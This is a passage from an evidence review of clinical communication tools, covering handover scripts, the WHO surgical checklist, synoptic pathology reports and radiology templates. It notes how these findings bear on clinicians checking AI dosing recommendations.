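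*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) tested a package of training, standard procedures, and a fixed time and place for handovers on ordinary wards. It used two other scripts, SIGNOUT? and iHAND. According to McCarthy and colleagues' summary, errors affected 4.8% of patients with the package and 4.1% without it, while preventable harm affected 0.8% with it and 1.5% without it. The study had 1,168 patients, so the difference in harm is about four people, too few to support a conclusion in either direction.

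A German pilot trial came closest to testing a form without a training package. In *Do Digital Handover Checklists Influence the Clinical Outcome Parameters* (2021), Verholen, Vogt and colleagues gave doctors on seven intensive care wards a tablet with a handover checklist covering the patient's situation, background, assessment, recommendations and risks, plus a read-back. In the comparison periods, the doctors used the same tablet with a different checklist, covering matters such as vaccination, insurance and rehabilitation. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that the doctors received only brief instructions. Since both periods involved a tablet, a checklist and the novelty of being in a study, the main difference was the checklist's content. Among 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and returns to intensive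 care did not differ significantly. All three outcomes depend on much besides handovers, so the trial could have missed a real improvement in communication.

McCarthy and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as moderate. They raised the rating from low, partly because the programme has a clear rationale and similar methods have worked in aviation. They also note that the evidence of benefit to patients comes almost entirely from the programme's developers, and that neither randomised trial of I-PASS found a significant effect on patients' outcomes. Their explanation is that the later studies used less sensitive measures and may have left out parts of the training.

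This explanation fits the American trial, which measured outcomes such as length of stay. It fits the Argentine trial less well, because that trial counted preventable harm and kept most of the package. But intensive care differs from a children's ward, and the Argentine researchers looked for harm only in patients' records. I-PASS with its full training probably reduces errors on some wards, but 23% looks optimistic for another hospital.

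### SBAR

SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) is a shorter script used mostly by nurses. A night nurse phoning about the man with pneumonia would say that his fever is back, he is on his third day of treatment and doctors halved his antibiotic today, the infection may be getting worse, and the doctor should come and review the dose. In the basic version, the doctor does not have to restate anything, although some variants add a read-back.

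McCarthy and colleagues rate the evidence for SBAR as low-certainty. They rely partly on a 2018 review by Müller and colleagues of 11 studies, mostly before-and-after comparisons. Five found significantly better outcomes for patients, but a third of the studies found no benefit. *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover*, a meta-analysis of mostly observational work, reports a strong suspicion of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print favourable results.

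People also struggle to keep to the script. A second review, by Lo and colleagues, covered 28 controlled studies and looked at fidelity, meaning how closely speakers followed SBAR. Large gains occurred only in classrooms, while gains in clinical work were small to moderate. Ten of the studies measured patients' outcomes, but none of the ten measured fidelity or clarity as well. If such a study finds no benefit, readers can't tell whether SBAR failed or staff hardly used it.

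*Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy* shows that a new format can change little. Researchers compared recorded handovers from emergency doctors to hospital doctors, 110 from before an extended version of the SBAR script was introduced and 110 from after. Doctors stated how severe the illness was in 7% of handovers before and 15% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Mentions of examination findings went from 35% to 29%, and the average handover became 13 seconds longer.

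Software can make a script easier to follow. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* tested an electronic script that extracts information from the patient's record and adds a score that warns of deterioration in children. After its introduction, handover errors and harmful events were less common, and nurses spent less time on documentation. But the study was not randomised and compared two separate periods.

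### Whether receivers notice a wrong statement

The trials above counted errors in care, harm to patients or items mentioned. None of them measured a detection rate, which would require planting a false statement in a handover and counting how many receivers questioned it. A fall in errors after I-PASS could mean that outgoing doctors made fewer mistakes, that receivers caught more of them, or that fewer instructions got lost during the handover.

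Nursing schools already use a similar test. In *Room of errors simulation for improving patient safety knowledge*, eight teams of students searched a room in which researchers had staged safety errors. The teams found 77% of the errors but only 56% of those involving a patient's identity, and only one team noticed that the bedsheets were soiled. The students were looking for errors, whereas a doctor starting a night shift is mainly trying to learn what to do.

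The same approach would work for AI recommendations. Researchers could give doctors a set of dosing reports, some with the outdated weight, and ask half of the doctors to restate each recommendation and its main reason before approving it. A doctor who has to explain why the dose should fall must at least find the clearance, and may wonder how the system calculated it. But she could also fill the box by pasting in the system's own sentence. A more specific question, such as which weight the estimate used and when it was measured, would be harder to answer without looking.

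An AI system should not necessarily correct the overseer's restatement the way the outgoing doctor corrects the incoming doctor's. Suppose the overseer writes that the man weighs 68 kg, because she has just seen him on the scales. A system that checked her answer against its own report would flag her figure as the mistake.

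## The surgical checklist and the gap between ticked and done

Like I-PASS, the surgical safety checklist is a script that staff speak aloud. Someone on the team also marks it as done, and hospitals and governments compile these records into compliance figures. Researchers have compared those figures with what teams did in the operating room.

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the checklist in 2008. The team goes through its 19 items at three pauses.

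| Pause | Who takes part | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, before anaesthesia | At least a nurse and an anaesthetist | Patient has confirmed identity, site, procedure and consent; site marked; anaesthesia safety check done; pulse oximeter (which measures oxygen in the blood) working; allergies known; airway risks assessed; preparations made for heavy bleeding |
| Time-out, before the first cut | The whole team | Everyone introduced by name and role; patient, site and procedure confirmed; surgeon's concerns; anaesthetist's concerns; nurses' concerns; antibiotics given within the past hour; scans on display |
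| Sign-out, before the patient leaves the room | Nurse, surgeon and anaesthetist | Procedure named; sponges, needles and instruments counted; specimens labelled; equipment problems raised; concerns about recovery |

Some checklist items confirm a fact that anyone in the room can verify, such as whether the scans are on display. Others are meant to start a conversation. For example, when the surgeon describes the difficult steps ahead, a nurse may realise that a piece of equipment is missing. A tick beside one of these items doesn't show whether the team had a real discussion or the surgeon just mumbled "nothing special".

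### Eight hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals, four of them in high-income countries. Trained data collectors, one at each hospital, recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

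This was a before-and-after study, because the researchers could not randomly assign the checklist to some operating rooms without its use spreading to the others. As with I-PASS, the form was only part of the programme, which also gave each hospital a local leader, training and a report on its own weak points. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew their hospital was in a study (the Hawthorne effect). A data collector watched 37.5% of the operations, and adjusting for the collector's presence did not change the result, but this does not rule out an effect from taking part in the study.

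Haynes and colleagues also tracked six safety steps, including timely antibiotics and the sponge count. Teams completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% after. But at one high-income hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though teams completed all six steps for 94% of patients in both periods. Better teamwork, chance or an effect of the study itself might explain that fall.

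At one of the poorer hospitals, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, although no patient there received all six steps in either period. The share of cases in which teams there gave antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. This one step may account for most of the improvement. The combined complication rate at the other hospitals still fell from about 10% to 7%.

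The four high-income hospitals are the fairest comparison for the later Canadian results. Their complication rate fell from 10.3% to 7.1%. Their death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Ontario's mandate

In 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist. The rule is still in force, and The Ottawa Hospital's *Surgical Safety Checklist* explains that public reporting is meant to inspire better performance and strengthen public confidence.

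Urbach, Govindarajan and Saskin (2014), in *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked each hospital when it had adopted a checklist, then used administrative health data to compare patient outcomes in the three months before adoption with those in the three months after. The 101 hospitals performed 109,341 operations in the first period and 106,370 in the second. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03) and complications from 3.86% to 3.82% (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.90 to 1.03).

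An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome after a change with the odds before it. For outcomes as rare as these, it nearly equals the ratio of the two risks, so 0.91 means about 9% fewer deaths. The interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, from about 140 deaths prevented per 100,000 operations to about 20 extra deaths. Ontario's figures therefore do not rule out a worthwhile benefit from the checklist.

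The Ontario results count strongly against a drop in deaths as large as the near-halving the eight hospitals reported, or even the one-third drop at the high-income sites. The result for complications is more decisive, because the largest reduction inside the interval is 10%, compared with 31% at the high-income hospitals in 2009. Both intervals account only for chance, and they describe the effect of introducing the checklist as Ontario's hospitals did, whether or not teams performed it properly.

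The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* reports that readmissions and emergency visits did not improve either. Of the 101 hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes among that many hospitals.

### Little effect or little use

One explanation is that the checklist does little where surgery is already fairly safe. Ontario's hospitals had a lower death rate before adopting it (0.71%) than the eight hospitals in the 2009 study had after adopting it (0.8%). On this view, much of the improvement in the 2009 study came from hospitals that had basic problems to fix, such as giving antibiotics late, or from the effects of running the study itself.

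Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, gave a different explanation in an editorial published with the Ontario study. The Hospitalist quotes him as saying that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used". Almost every hospital had reported compliance near 100%, but Leape thought hospitals everywhere game such figures. He added that three months was too short to see an effect even with full use, and that governments should not mandate a practice before it has become the norm.

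The argument about time is the weaker part of his reply. The eight hospitals introduced the checklist within a month and began collecting data in the first week of use. Most finished within three months. If that was long enough for complications to fall by 36% there, it should have been long enough for some drop in Ontario, unless Ontario's hospitals were much less prepared.

Poor use could explain more. If a properly performed checklist cuts deaths and complications by a third, a badly performed one does nothing, and Ontario's teams performed it properly in half of their operations, then deaths and complications would each fall by about a sixth. That is inside Ontario's interval for deaths but outside its interval for complications. For complications to fall by only 10%, teams would have to perform the checklist properly in only about 30% of operations. So Leape's explanation requires either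 very poor use or a smaller benefit than the 2009 study found.

It is plausible that teams used the checklist very poorly. In 2011, Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario (*Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, 2014). Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete anyway. An Ontario surgeon explained that nurses were "biased to mark it complete", because otherwise a manager would ask why the operation had gone ahead. Only 22 of the 607 doctors invited took part, so the interviews cannot show how common this was.

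Critics and defenders also disagree about how much help the hospitals had. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the objection that Ontario's staff received educational material but no formal training. According to The Hospitalist, 97 hospitals said they had used a special intervention or educational programme. Both accounts may be true, since a programme can consist of a memo and a poster. Several people told Gagliardi and colleagues that they had learned of the checklist by letter or memo.

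Research since then has not settled the matter. Cristancho, Lingard and Mitchell, in *Mobilizing or standing still?*, reviewed 25 highly cited papers from 2009 to 2016 and describe a change from early enthusiasm to mixed results. Møller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Al Abbas and others that linked performing the checklist better to better patient outcomes. That fits Leape's view, but teams that take the checklist seriously probably do other things well too, which could also explain the better outcomes.

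### What observers saw

Britain's National Health Service also made the checklist mandatory, and its hospitals' own audits showed high compliance. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) observed 294 operations at five hospitals. Teams attempted the time-out in 87.4% of operations and the sign-out in 8.8%. They communicated all the required information in 54.9% of attempted time-outs, or 48% of all operations. The share of time-outs with all the information ranged from 15% to 83% across hospitals, but teams in different surgical specialties attempted the pauses about equally often. The researchers concluded that the differences had more to do with how each hospital was run than with specialty, and that the sign-out may not fit the way teams finish an operation.

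An Australian hospital had a far wider gap. In *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) found 100% compliance in the patients' notes but 3.5% when they watched. A strict definition alone can produce a very low figure. If an operation counts as compliant only when the team completes all 19 items, and the team completes each item 84% of the time independently of the others, fewer than 4% of operations will count. The 3.5% therefore need not mean that teams ignored the checklist, although the notes recorded none of the lapses.

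Møller and colleagues avoided this problem by counting individual items. They studied 45 gynaecological operations in one Danish operating room, where a recording system captured video and sound. The hospital used its own 28-item version of the checklist, which a nurse ticked off on a computer. According to the record, teams completed 89% of the items on average. According to the video, they completed 47%. The gap varied greatly from item to item:

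| Item | Ticked in the record | Spoken on video |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at time-out | 100% | 100% |
| Surgeon's expected critical events | 91% | 69% |
| Sponges, needles and instruments counted* | 100% | 42% |
| Whether antibiotics are needed | 69% | 11% |
| Team introductions | 96% | 7% |
| Pulse oximeter working | 80% | 2% |

*Among operations with a sign-out.

Some of these gaps are items that staff completed but that did not count, because the researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Staff checked the oximeter silently. They counted the sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before the surgeon closed the wound, which left time for a sponge to go missing. Team introductions are different, because saying them aloud is the whole task. The teams had a median of 42 seconds for the eight items of the time-out, or about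 five seconds each.

Other audits found smaller gaps. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a 2016 study by Salgado at an American hospital that had reported 97.6% compliance. Audio recordings showed that staff performed the checklist precisely 73.6% of the time. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019) found that teams in Basel completed 96% to 100% of time-out items but only 22% of sign-outs. By contrast, *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* reports that observed teams at 11 hospitals completed an average of 27% of the checklist. The gap is therefore not inevitable, but a hospital cannot tell from its records how large its own gap is.

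Moving the checklist to a screen does not close the gap. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) compared reports with recordings of 212 blood-vessel procedures at a Belgian centre. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), an editorial on the study, notes that teams completed fewer items with the electronic form than with paper, although they communicated about equally well. The two forms were not randomly assigned, so the difference may have other causes. More experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist.

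### How a compliance figure misleads

At a hospital that must publish its checklist compliance, a surgeon might confirm the patient's name and the procedure, then ask for the scalpel before anyone has introduced themselves or mentioned antibiotics. The nurse at the computer might still tick every box, because that takes a few seconds, while leaving two blank could mean a conversation with a manager, and perhaps with the surgeon. As Turley and Brindle point out, the person who reports compliance belongs to the team whose performance is in question.

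A tick is evidence that the team did a step only if it is less likely when the team skips the step. Møller and colleagues' totals imply that teams introduced themselves in three of 45 operations. The nurse ticked the box for introductions in all three, but also in 40 of the 42 operations without them. The nurse ticked the box for antibiotics in three of the five operations where someone raised the subject and in 28 of the 40 where nobody did. The numbers are small, but anyone reading these two boxes would have learned almost nothing about what the team had said.

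The hospital then combines the ticks into one percentage. Some items, such as the patient's identity, are nearly always true, which makes the other ticks look more credible. The percentage leaves out who was in the room and whether they were listening. In the British audit, the whole team was present for 77.4% of the time-outs.

A manager who sees 98% has no obvious reason to send anyone to watch an operation, so nobody discovers the gap. This false assurance differs from the kind that affects the reader of a single report. The manager never sees the operation, and collecting more ticks from nurses under the same pressure makes the figure look more solid without making it more reliable.

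Documented compliance also could not show improvement, because it started at 100%. Brown and colleagues replaced the hospital's paper checklist with a reusable laminated one, ran an education campaign and coached staff. Observed compliance rose from 3.5% to 63%. If nurses had begun to leave boxes blank for checks they had not done, documented compliance would have fallen, and under public reporting the hospital would have looked worse as it became safer.

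Finally, the compliance figure misleads people who want to know whether the checklist works. Nearly all of Ontario's hospitals reported compliance close to 100%, so Urbach and colleagues could not use those reports to test whether patients did better where teams actually used the checklist. If actual use varied as much in Ontario as it did among the five British hospitals, the reports lacked the information most needed to choose between Leape's explanation and the simpler one that the checklist has little effect.

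The same thing could happen with AI recommendations. Suppose a hospital requires doctors to tick "data and dates checked" before they approve a change of dose, and 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Doctors who check the data catch 60% of the wrong ones, and doctors who only tick the box catch 10%. If every tick is true, doctors miss 20 errors. If only half the ticks are true, they miss about 33. The hospital would record 100% compliance in both cases.

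A hospital can find out whether ticked items are being done without watching every case. From 45 operations, Møller and colleagues estimated that the average share of completed items in that operating room was between 43% and 50%. Observation could be easier with AI recommendations, because software can record whether the doctor opened the patient's weight before approving the levofloxacin dose. The tick is probably false if she never opened it, though she may still have missed the date if she did.

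## Required fields in cancer pathology reports

When a surgeon removes a tumour, a pathologist examines the tissue and reports what kind of cancer it is, how far it has spread and whether the surgeon removed all of it. Surgeons and oncologists rely on this report to choose further treatment. Pathologists traditionally wrote it as free text, but many now use synoptic reporting, in which every required item has a label followed by an answer.

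The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories, has published lists of these items for different cancers since 1986. CAP's *Definition of Synoptic Reporting* (2018) includes a sample report on a removed prostate. Some of its lines are:

| Label | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gleason primary pattern | Grade 4 | How abnormal the most common pattern of cancer looks, up to 5 |
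| Gleason secondary pattern | Grade 3 | The same for the second most common pattern |
| Gleason tertiary pattern | Not applicable | There is no third pattern to grade |
| Gleason score | 7 | The first two grades added together |
| Margins | Positive, left posterior | Cancer reaches the cut edge, so some may remain in the patient |

CAP's *Cancer Protocols Frequently Asked Questions* explains how accreditation enforces the format. A laboratory must include all the required items in at least 90% of its eligible reports, and it audits itself once a year. "Core" items need an answer whether or not they apply, while "conditional" items need one only when they do. After CAP changes a list, laboratories have eight months to adopt the new version before they risk a mark against their accreditation. Compliance can be checked from the reports alone, unlike compliance with a surgical checklist.

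In 2010, CAP recommended the format but did not yet require it. That year, its president complained in CAP Today's *President's Desk* that long synoptic sections were hard to read and that minor items got in the way of critical ones.

The rule also covers only specimens from the main operation to remove a primary cancer, not biopsies or specimens in which the pathologist finds no cancer. Doctors usually diagnose cancer from a biopsy, so pathologists normally fill in the required form after the diagnosis. The form can therefore do little to prevent the most basic error, mistaking a harmless growth for cancer or the reverse.

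### Completeness and corrections

Required fields make reports more complete. *The effects of implementing synoptic pathology reporting in cancer diagnosis* (Sluijter, van Lonkhuijzen and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 33 studies. Of the 14 that measured overall completeness, 13 found an improvement. Pathologists writing free text seldom left out the type of tumour, but they often left out the margins or whether cancer had entered blood vessels or nerves. In one Australian series of breast cancers, the share of reports that covered invasion of blood or lymph vessels rose from 31% to 97%.

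Much of the gain seems to come from reminding pathologists what to include, which a less formal prompt can also do. *Impact of template-based synoptic reporting on completeness of surgical pathology reports* (Schaad, Berezowska and colleagues, 2023) compared 200 free-text reports with 200 synoptic ones at a Swiss university institute. The free-text reports contained 77% of the mandatory items and the synoptic reports 98%. But for colon cancer, the pathologists already dictated their free-text reports from a template, and every item on it appeared in more than 90% of those reports. Tumour deposits, which the template omitted, appeared in 7% of the free-text reports and 86% of the synoptic ones.

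Pathologists recorded one entry, "additional pathologic findings", less often in synoptic lung reports (59%) than in free-text ones (86%). The new template included an instruction to delete the line if it did not apply, and Schaad and colleagues suspect that this led pathologists to drop findings of no clinical importance. That may be harmless, but pathologists evidently won't always use an open field at the end of a form.

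The way a laboratory produces its reports also affects their quality. Baptist Hospital in Miami used four methods between 2004 and 2016:

| Method | Reports | Complete | Later corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP's checklists as published | 6,139 | 84% | 91 (1.5%) |
| The same checklists with a consistent layout and no optional items | 1,043 | 94% | 10 (1.0%) |
| Preset labels, with a secretary typing the answers | 468 | 98% | 7 (1.5%) |
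| Web form with lists of answers and a warning for skipped items | 386 | 100% | 1 (0.3%) |

(The hospital gave the first correction rate as 1.8%, but 91 of 6,139 is 1.5%.)

The hospital counted only amendments, which are clerical corrections such as fixing a misspelling or a cancer stage that contradicted the described extent of the tumour. Its figures therefore don't measure wrong diagnoses. The web form's count of one correction may also be too low. The hospital counted reports from August to October 2016 and submitted its results for publication in November, which left little time for errors to be found.

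With the preset labels, a pathologist dictated the answers. When the pathologist skipped an item, some secretaries assumed the omission was deliberate and deleted the line, which hid the gap. The web form instead left the warning "YOU MISSED THIS ITEM" in the draft for the pathologist to see when editing. But the form's designers left one required item off the version for cancer of the womb lining, so for a month every report on that cancer lacked it. The hospital excluded this mistake from its completeness figures.

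Three of the hospital's staff and a New York pathologist later reviewed the wider evidence in *Synoptic Reporting* (Renshaw, Mena-Allauca et al., 2018). They found that reports with more required items contain more errors, especially when people fill them in by hand. Entering the same information twice also causes errors, because the two entries may disagree. An organisation that keeps adding fields to improve safety may therefore make its reports less accurate.

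### What readers do when a line is missing

Completeness measures what a report's author included. Renshaw, Mena-Allauca and Gould (2016) instead tested readers, using a computer quiz that recorded accuracy and speed. The 16 participants included doctors, cancer registrars (who enter cases into databases), other medical staff and people without a medical job, but no pathologists. They had to find specific facts in prostate reports that presented Gleason grades in different ways.

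In the standard layout, the primary, secondary and tertiary grades and the total score each had their own line, and readers were right 97% of the time. When the report left out the tertiary grade because it did not apply, accuracy fell to 72% and readers took 63% longer, although the two layouts were supposed to convey the same information.

This is probably because a reader who finds "Gleason tertiary pattern: Not applicable" can stop looking. Without that line, the reader has to search the whole report to confirm that the item is missing, and then guess why. The tumour may have no third pattern, the pathologist may have forgotten to look for one, or a secretary may have deleted the line. An explicit "not applicable" shows that the pathologist considered the item.

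In *College of American Pathologists Cancer Protocols*, Strickland-Marmol, Muro-Cacho and colleagues (2016) tested fallopian tube cancer reports on participants from several health care backgrounds, who similarly made wrong assumptions about items the reports left out. Participants were faster and more accurate when the answers were in a column, and did better with short sentences and uniform wording.

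Sixteen readers is a small sample, and people who use these reports every day might learn that a missing line means "not applicable". They still could not tell a deliberate omission from an accidental one. CAP's samples use several entries that keep such cases apart:

| Entry | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | The item has no meaning for this tumour |
| Not identified | The pathologist looked and did not find it |
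| Cannot be determined | The pathologist could not tell |
| No lymph nodes submitted or found | There were no nodes to examine |
| No line at all | Any of the above, or a mistake |

CAP nevertheless lets pathologists drop conditional items that do not apply. Hewer, in *The Oncologist's Guide to Synoptic Reporting*, calls this an acceptable way to keep reports short. Length is a fair concern, but the quiz suggests that these are the wrong lines to cut. A laboratory could instead remove optional items and keep a line for every required one.

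The wording of a negative answer matters too. Hewer explains that pathologists prefer "not identified" to "absent" because they can rarely prove absence. But according to *Synoptic Reporting*, writers sometimes forget "no" and "not", and readers overlook them. Readers also misread "involved" and "uninvolved" much more often than "positive" and "free". Several of CAP's 2018 samples still describe clear margins as "uninvolved".

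The prostate quiz tested two other layouts. One put the primary and secondary grades and the total on a single line, with the tertiary grade below, and readers found facts 18% faster than in the standard layout. The other put everything on one line, which made readers 24% faster and raised accuracy to 100%. Yet none of the 16 participants preferred the first of these, and only seven preferred the second. Their preferences were somewhat informative, since none of them liked the version with the missing line, but a hospital that chose a format by polling its doctors could easily pick a slower one.

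These results apply fairly directly to the AI dosing report. If the system finds no recent body weight and leaves out the line for weight, the doctor may assume that the weight was unremarkable. The entry "Weight in the past month: none recorded" would alert her to the problem, but it is useful only if the system has searched the chart.

### Facts that readers misunderstand

Readers can find the right line in a report and still misunderstand it. *Clinicians talk shop* (Titus, 2003) describes a study by Powsner and colleagues (2000) in which surgeons misunderstood pathologists' reports 30% of the time. A urologist told Titus that he wanted a separate line for each fact, such as the Gleason score and tumour size, because he had to sort through paragraphs and hope that he had interpreted them correctly.

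Synoptic reports include a line for each required field, but they do not explain the terms. Robert Homer, one of Powsner's co-authors, told Titus that standard criteria make a report clearer to doctors who know them and "completely opaque to the people who don't". For example, a surgeon who has never heard of a tertiary pattern gains little from a report that lists it as "not applicable".

Including a fact in a report also doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. Titus recounts a case in which a radiologist noticed an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst, while reading images from a kidney biopsy. The radiologist dictated a note about it and left others to pass it on. Six months later the aneurysm ruptured and the patient died. A kidney specialist who was an expert witness in the case said the radiologist's defence was that the report had mentioned the aneurysm.

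### Complete reports with wrong answers

Like Fletcher's ten factual questions about patient records, the prostate quiz tested whether readers could find information, not whether they noticed errors in it. A reader who accurately retrieved a mistaken Gleason score would have been marked right.

One of CAP's own sample reports has an acceptable format but the wrong grade group. Besides the score, pathologists assign each prostate cancer to one of five grade groups. A tumour with a primary grade of 4 and a secondary grade of 3 (4+3) belongs in group 3, while a 3+4 tumour is less aggressive and belongs in group 2. One CAP sample correctly puts a 4+3 tumour in group 3, but the next wrongly puts a 3+4 tumour there too. CAP supplies these samples to train its inspectors and presents both as acceptable synoptic reports. It rejects a free-text kidney report that contains every required item, because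 the items lack labels.

Pathologists can also disagree about what to enter in a required field. *Significant Inter- and Intralaboratory Variation in Gleason Grading of Prostate Cancer* examined 38,321 reports from 40 Dutch laboratories, about a third of them synoptic. The share of cancers placed in the lowest grade group ranged from 19.7% at one laboratory to 44.3% at another. Some laboratories may see more early cancers than others, but the gap is so wide that pathologists probably also graded similar tissue differently. Requiring a grade in every report does not resolve such disagreements.

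The best evidence that required fields might improve the diagnosis itself comes from bowel cancer. *Improvement of Care in Patients With Colorectal Cancer* (Sluijter, van Workum et al., 2019) followed 72,859 Dutch patients as structured reports were introduced nationally. After adjustment for differences such as age and cancer stage, patients with structured reports had a 6% lower risk of death (hazard ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 0.97). Among patients with high-risk stage II colon cancer, 19.6% of those with structured reports received chemotherapy, compared with 15.1% of those with free-text reports.

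The reports were not randomly assigned, and hospitals that adopted the new form early may have had better cancer teams. Sluijter and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole effect.

They also argue that pathologists assessed the tissue more accurately with the form, because the findings in structured reports predicted survival better. This argument is weak because the statistic they compared, the Akaike information criterion, can rank models fitted to the same patients but also grows with the number of deaths. The free-text group was larger and had longer follow-up, so its value could be worse even if the pathologists were equally accurate. None of these studies tested accuracy directly by having a second pathologist re-examine a sample of the tissue without seeing the original report.

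Lymph node counts are more persuasive evidence. To find out whether bowel cancer has spread, a pathologist searches the removed tissue for nodes, and a hasty search can miss one that contains cancer. Pathologists examined at least ten nodes in 89.3% of cases with structured reports and 77.3% of cases with free-text reports. Counts were already rising before structured reports came into use, but the difference remained after adjustment for year of diagnosis.

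If the form caused the increase, it probably did so by drawing pathologists' attention to the node count, which shows how thoroughly they had searched. A doctor who reads that the pathologist found four nodes has a reason to ask for another search. The form can hardly have helped by reminding pathologists to record the count, because free-text reports already gave it 99.5% of the time.

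## Radiology reports written to a template

A pathologist usually fills in the cancer form after making the diagnosis. Radiologists, who interpret X-rays and other scans, often dictate their reports while still looking at the images, so a template can affect the diagnosis itself. It may prompt a radiologist to examine a part of the scan that would otherwise get little attention, but it may also draw the radiologist's eyes from the scan to the template.

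*Structured reporting in radiology* (Nobel, van Geel and Robben, 2021) divides templates into two kinds. A structured layout lists the headings or items that a report must cover, and the radiologist chooses the words under each. Structured content also limits the answers to menu choices. The six-field dosing form has a structured layout. If its confidence field accepted only "low", "medium" or "high", that field would have structured content.

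### What a checklist adds to the search

In 2014 Lin, Powell and Kagetsu compared free-text and checklist reports by trainee radiologists on CT scans of the neck. According to a summary by Nobel and colleagues, trainees using the checklist missed significantly fewer findings other than fractures, but the rate of missed fractures did not change.

The likely reason is that a doctor who orders a neck scan after a car crash wants to know about fractures, so the resident looks for them with or without a form. Nobody has asked about the thyroid gland or the tops of the lungs, which also appear on the scan. A line for each on the form gives the resident a reason to look there. But a line labelled "fractures" doesn't help a resident who has looked at a hairline crack and not recognised it.

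Two other before-and-after studies fit this explanation. *Effect of standardized reporting template on turnaround times* (Mehta, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) examined 266 urgent scans for suspected pressure on the spinal cord or the nerves below it. Murphy writes in *Standardized reporting templates reduce residents' on-call turnaround times* that residents reported in 47 minutes with a template, instead of 54. They detected the condition as often as before, as one would expect when the request already names it.

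By contrast, *Reporting frequency of radiology findings increases after introducing visual rating scales* looked at head scans of patients with memory problems, in whom shrinkage of the inner temporal lobe can be a sign of dementia. Before the department introduced a template, 29% of reports mentioned that area, and radiologists identified 10% of the cases of shrinkage. With the template, those figures rose to 76% and 55%, but only 29% of reports covered all four features on the template.

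In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students* (2017), Kok, Abed and Robben report a randomised experiment in which 40 students looked for abnormalities on 18 chest X-rays. Twenty of the students had a checklist of body regions, pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses. On X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities, and those without it found 41.9%. On X-rays with a single abnormality, the two groups did about equally well (27.5% with the checklist and 25.0% without), but the test included only three such X-rays. People who find one abnormality tend to stop searching, and a list of the remaining regions gives them a reason to continue.

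Experienced radiologists may already have such a list in their heads. Kok and colleagues cite an experiment by Berbaum and others in which a checklist interfered with experienced radiologists' usual way of reading a chest X-ray. They also cite a study by Sibbald and others in which checking a diagnosis against a list improved doctors' accuracy only if they could go back to the patient's information. On that evidence, a checklist that comes with an AI recommendation may not help an overseer much if they can't easily open the patient's chart.

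### Checklists that did not help

Lin's co-author Powell had a worse result with a checklist for CT scans of the face. *Checklists May Be Safe, But They Don't Teach* (Powell, Silberzweig and colleagues, 2012) reports what happened when two training programmes introduced it. One programme required the checklist, and residents used it for 84.7% of scans. The share of scans with a missed finding there rose from 15.7% in the year before to 27.2% in the six months after. At the other programme, residents used the checklist for only 2.7% of scans, and the share with a missed finding rose from 16.5% to 20.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Half of the 18 residents who answered a survey said the checklist hindered their search.

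The researchers identified misses from the corrections that senior radiologists added to residents' reports. Senior radiologists who knew about the new checklist may have started correcting omissions they had previously let pass, which could explain the small rise in recorded misses at the programme where almost nobody used the checklist. But the rise was much larger where residents did use it, so the checklist itself may well have done harm.

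A template for scans of the arteries in the head and neck had the opposite result at the Mayo Clinic. *Structured Head and Neck CT Angiography Reporting Reduces Resident Revision Rates* (2018) describes a form that listed the critical findings to check on every such scan. Radiology Business reports that residents' reports were revised half as often when residents used the form. Neither study was randomised, and both relied on corrections to residents' reports, so we can't tell from them why the two forms seemed to have opposite effects.

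Radiologists sometimes miss a finding even when the form has a question about it. *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology* (Bink, Benner and colleagues, 2018) compared ordinary reports on brain tumours with reports that an expert wrote on a detailed form. The form made the reports much more complete. Yet the expert did not record a second tumour, on a nerve, or a bulging artery or a small stroke, although the form had questions about tumours, blood vessels and the type of image that shows a fresh stroke. A surgeon reading the completed form would have had little reason to suspect any of the three.

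### An experiment with menus

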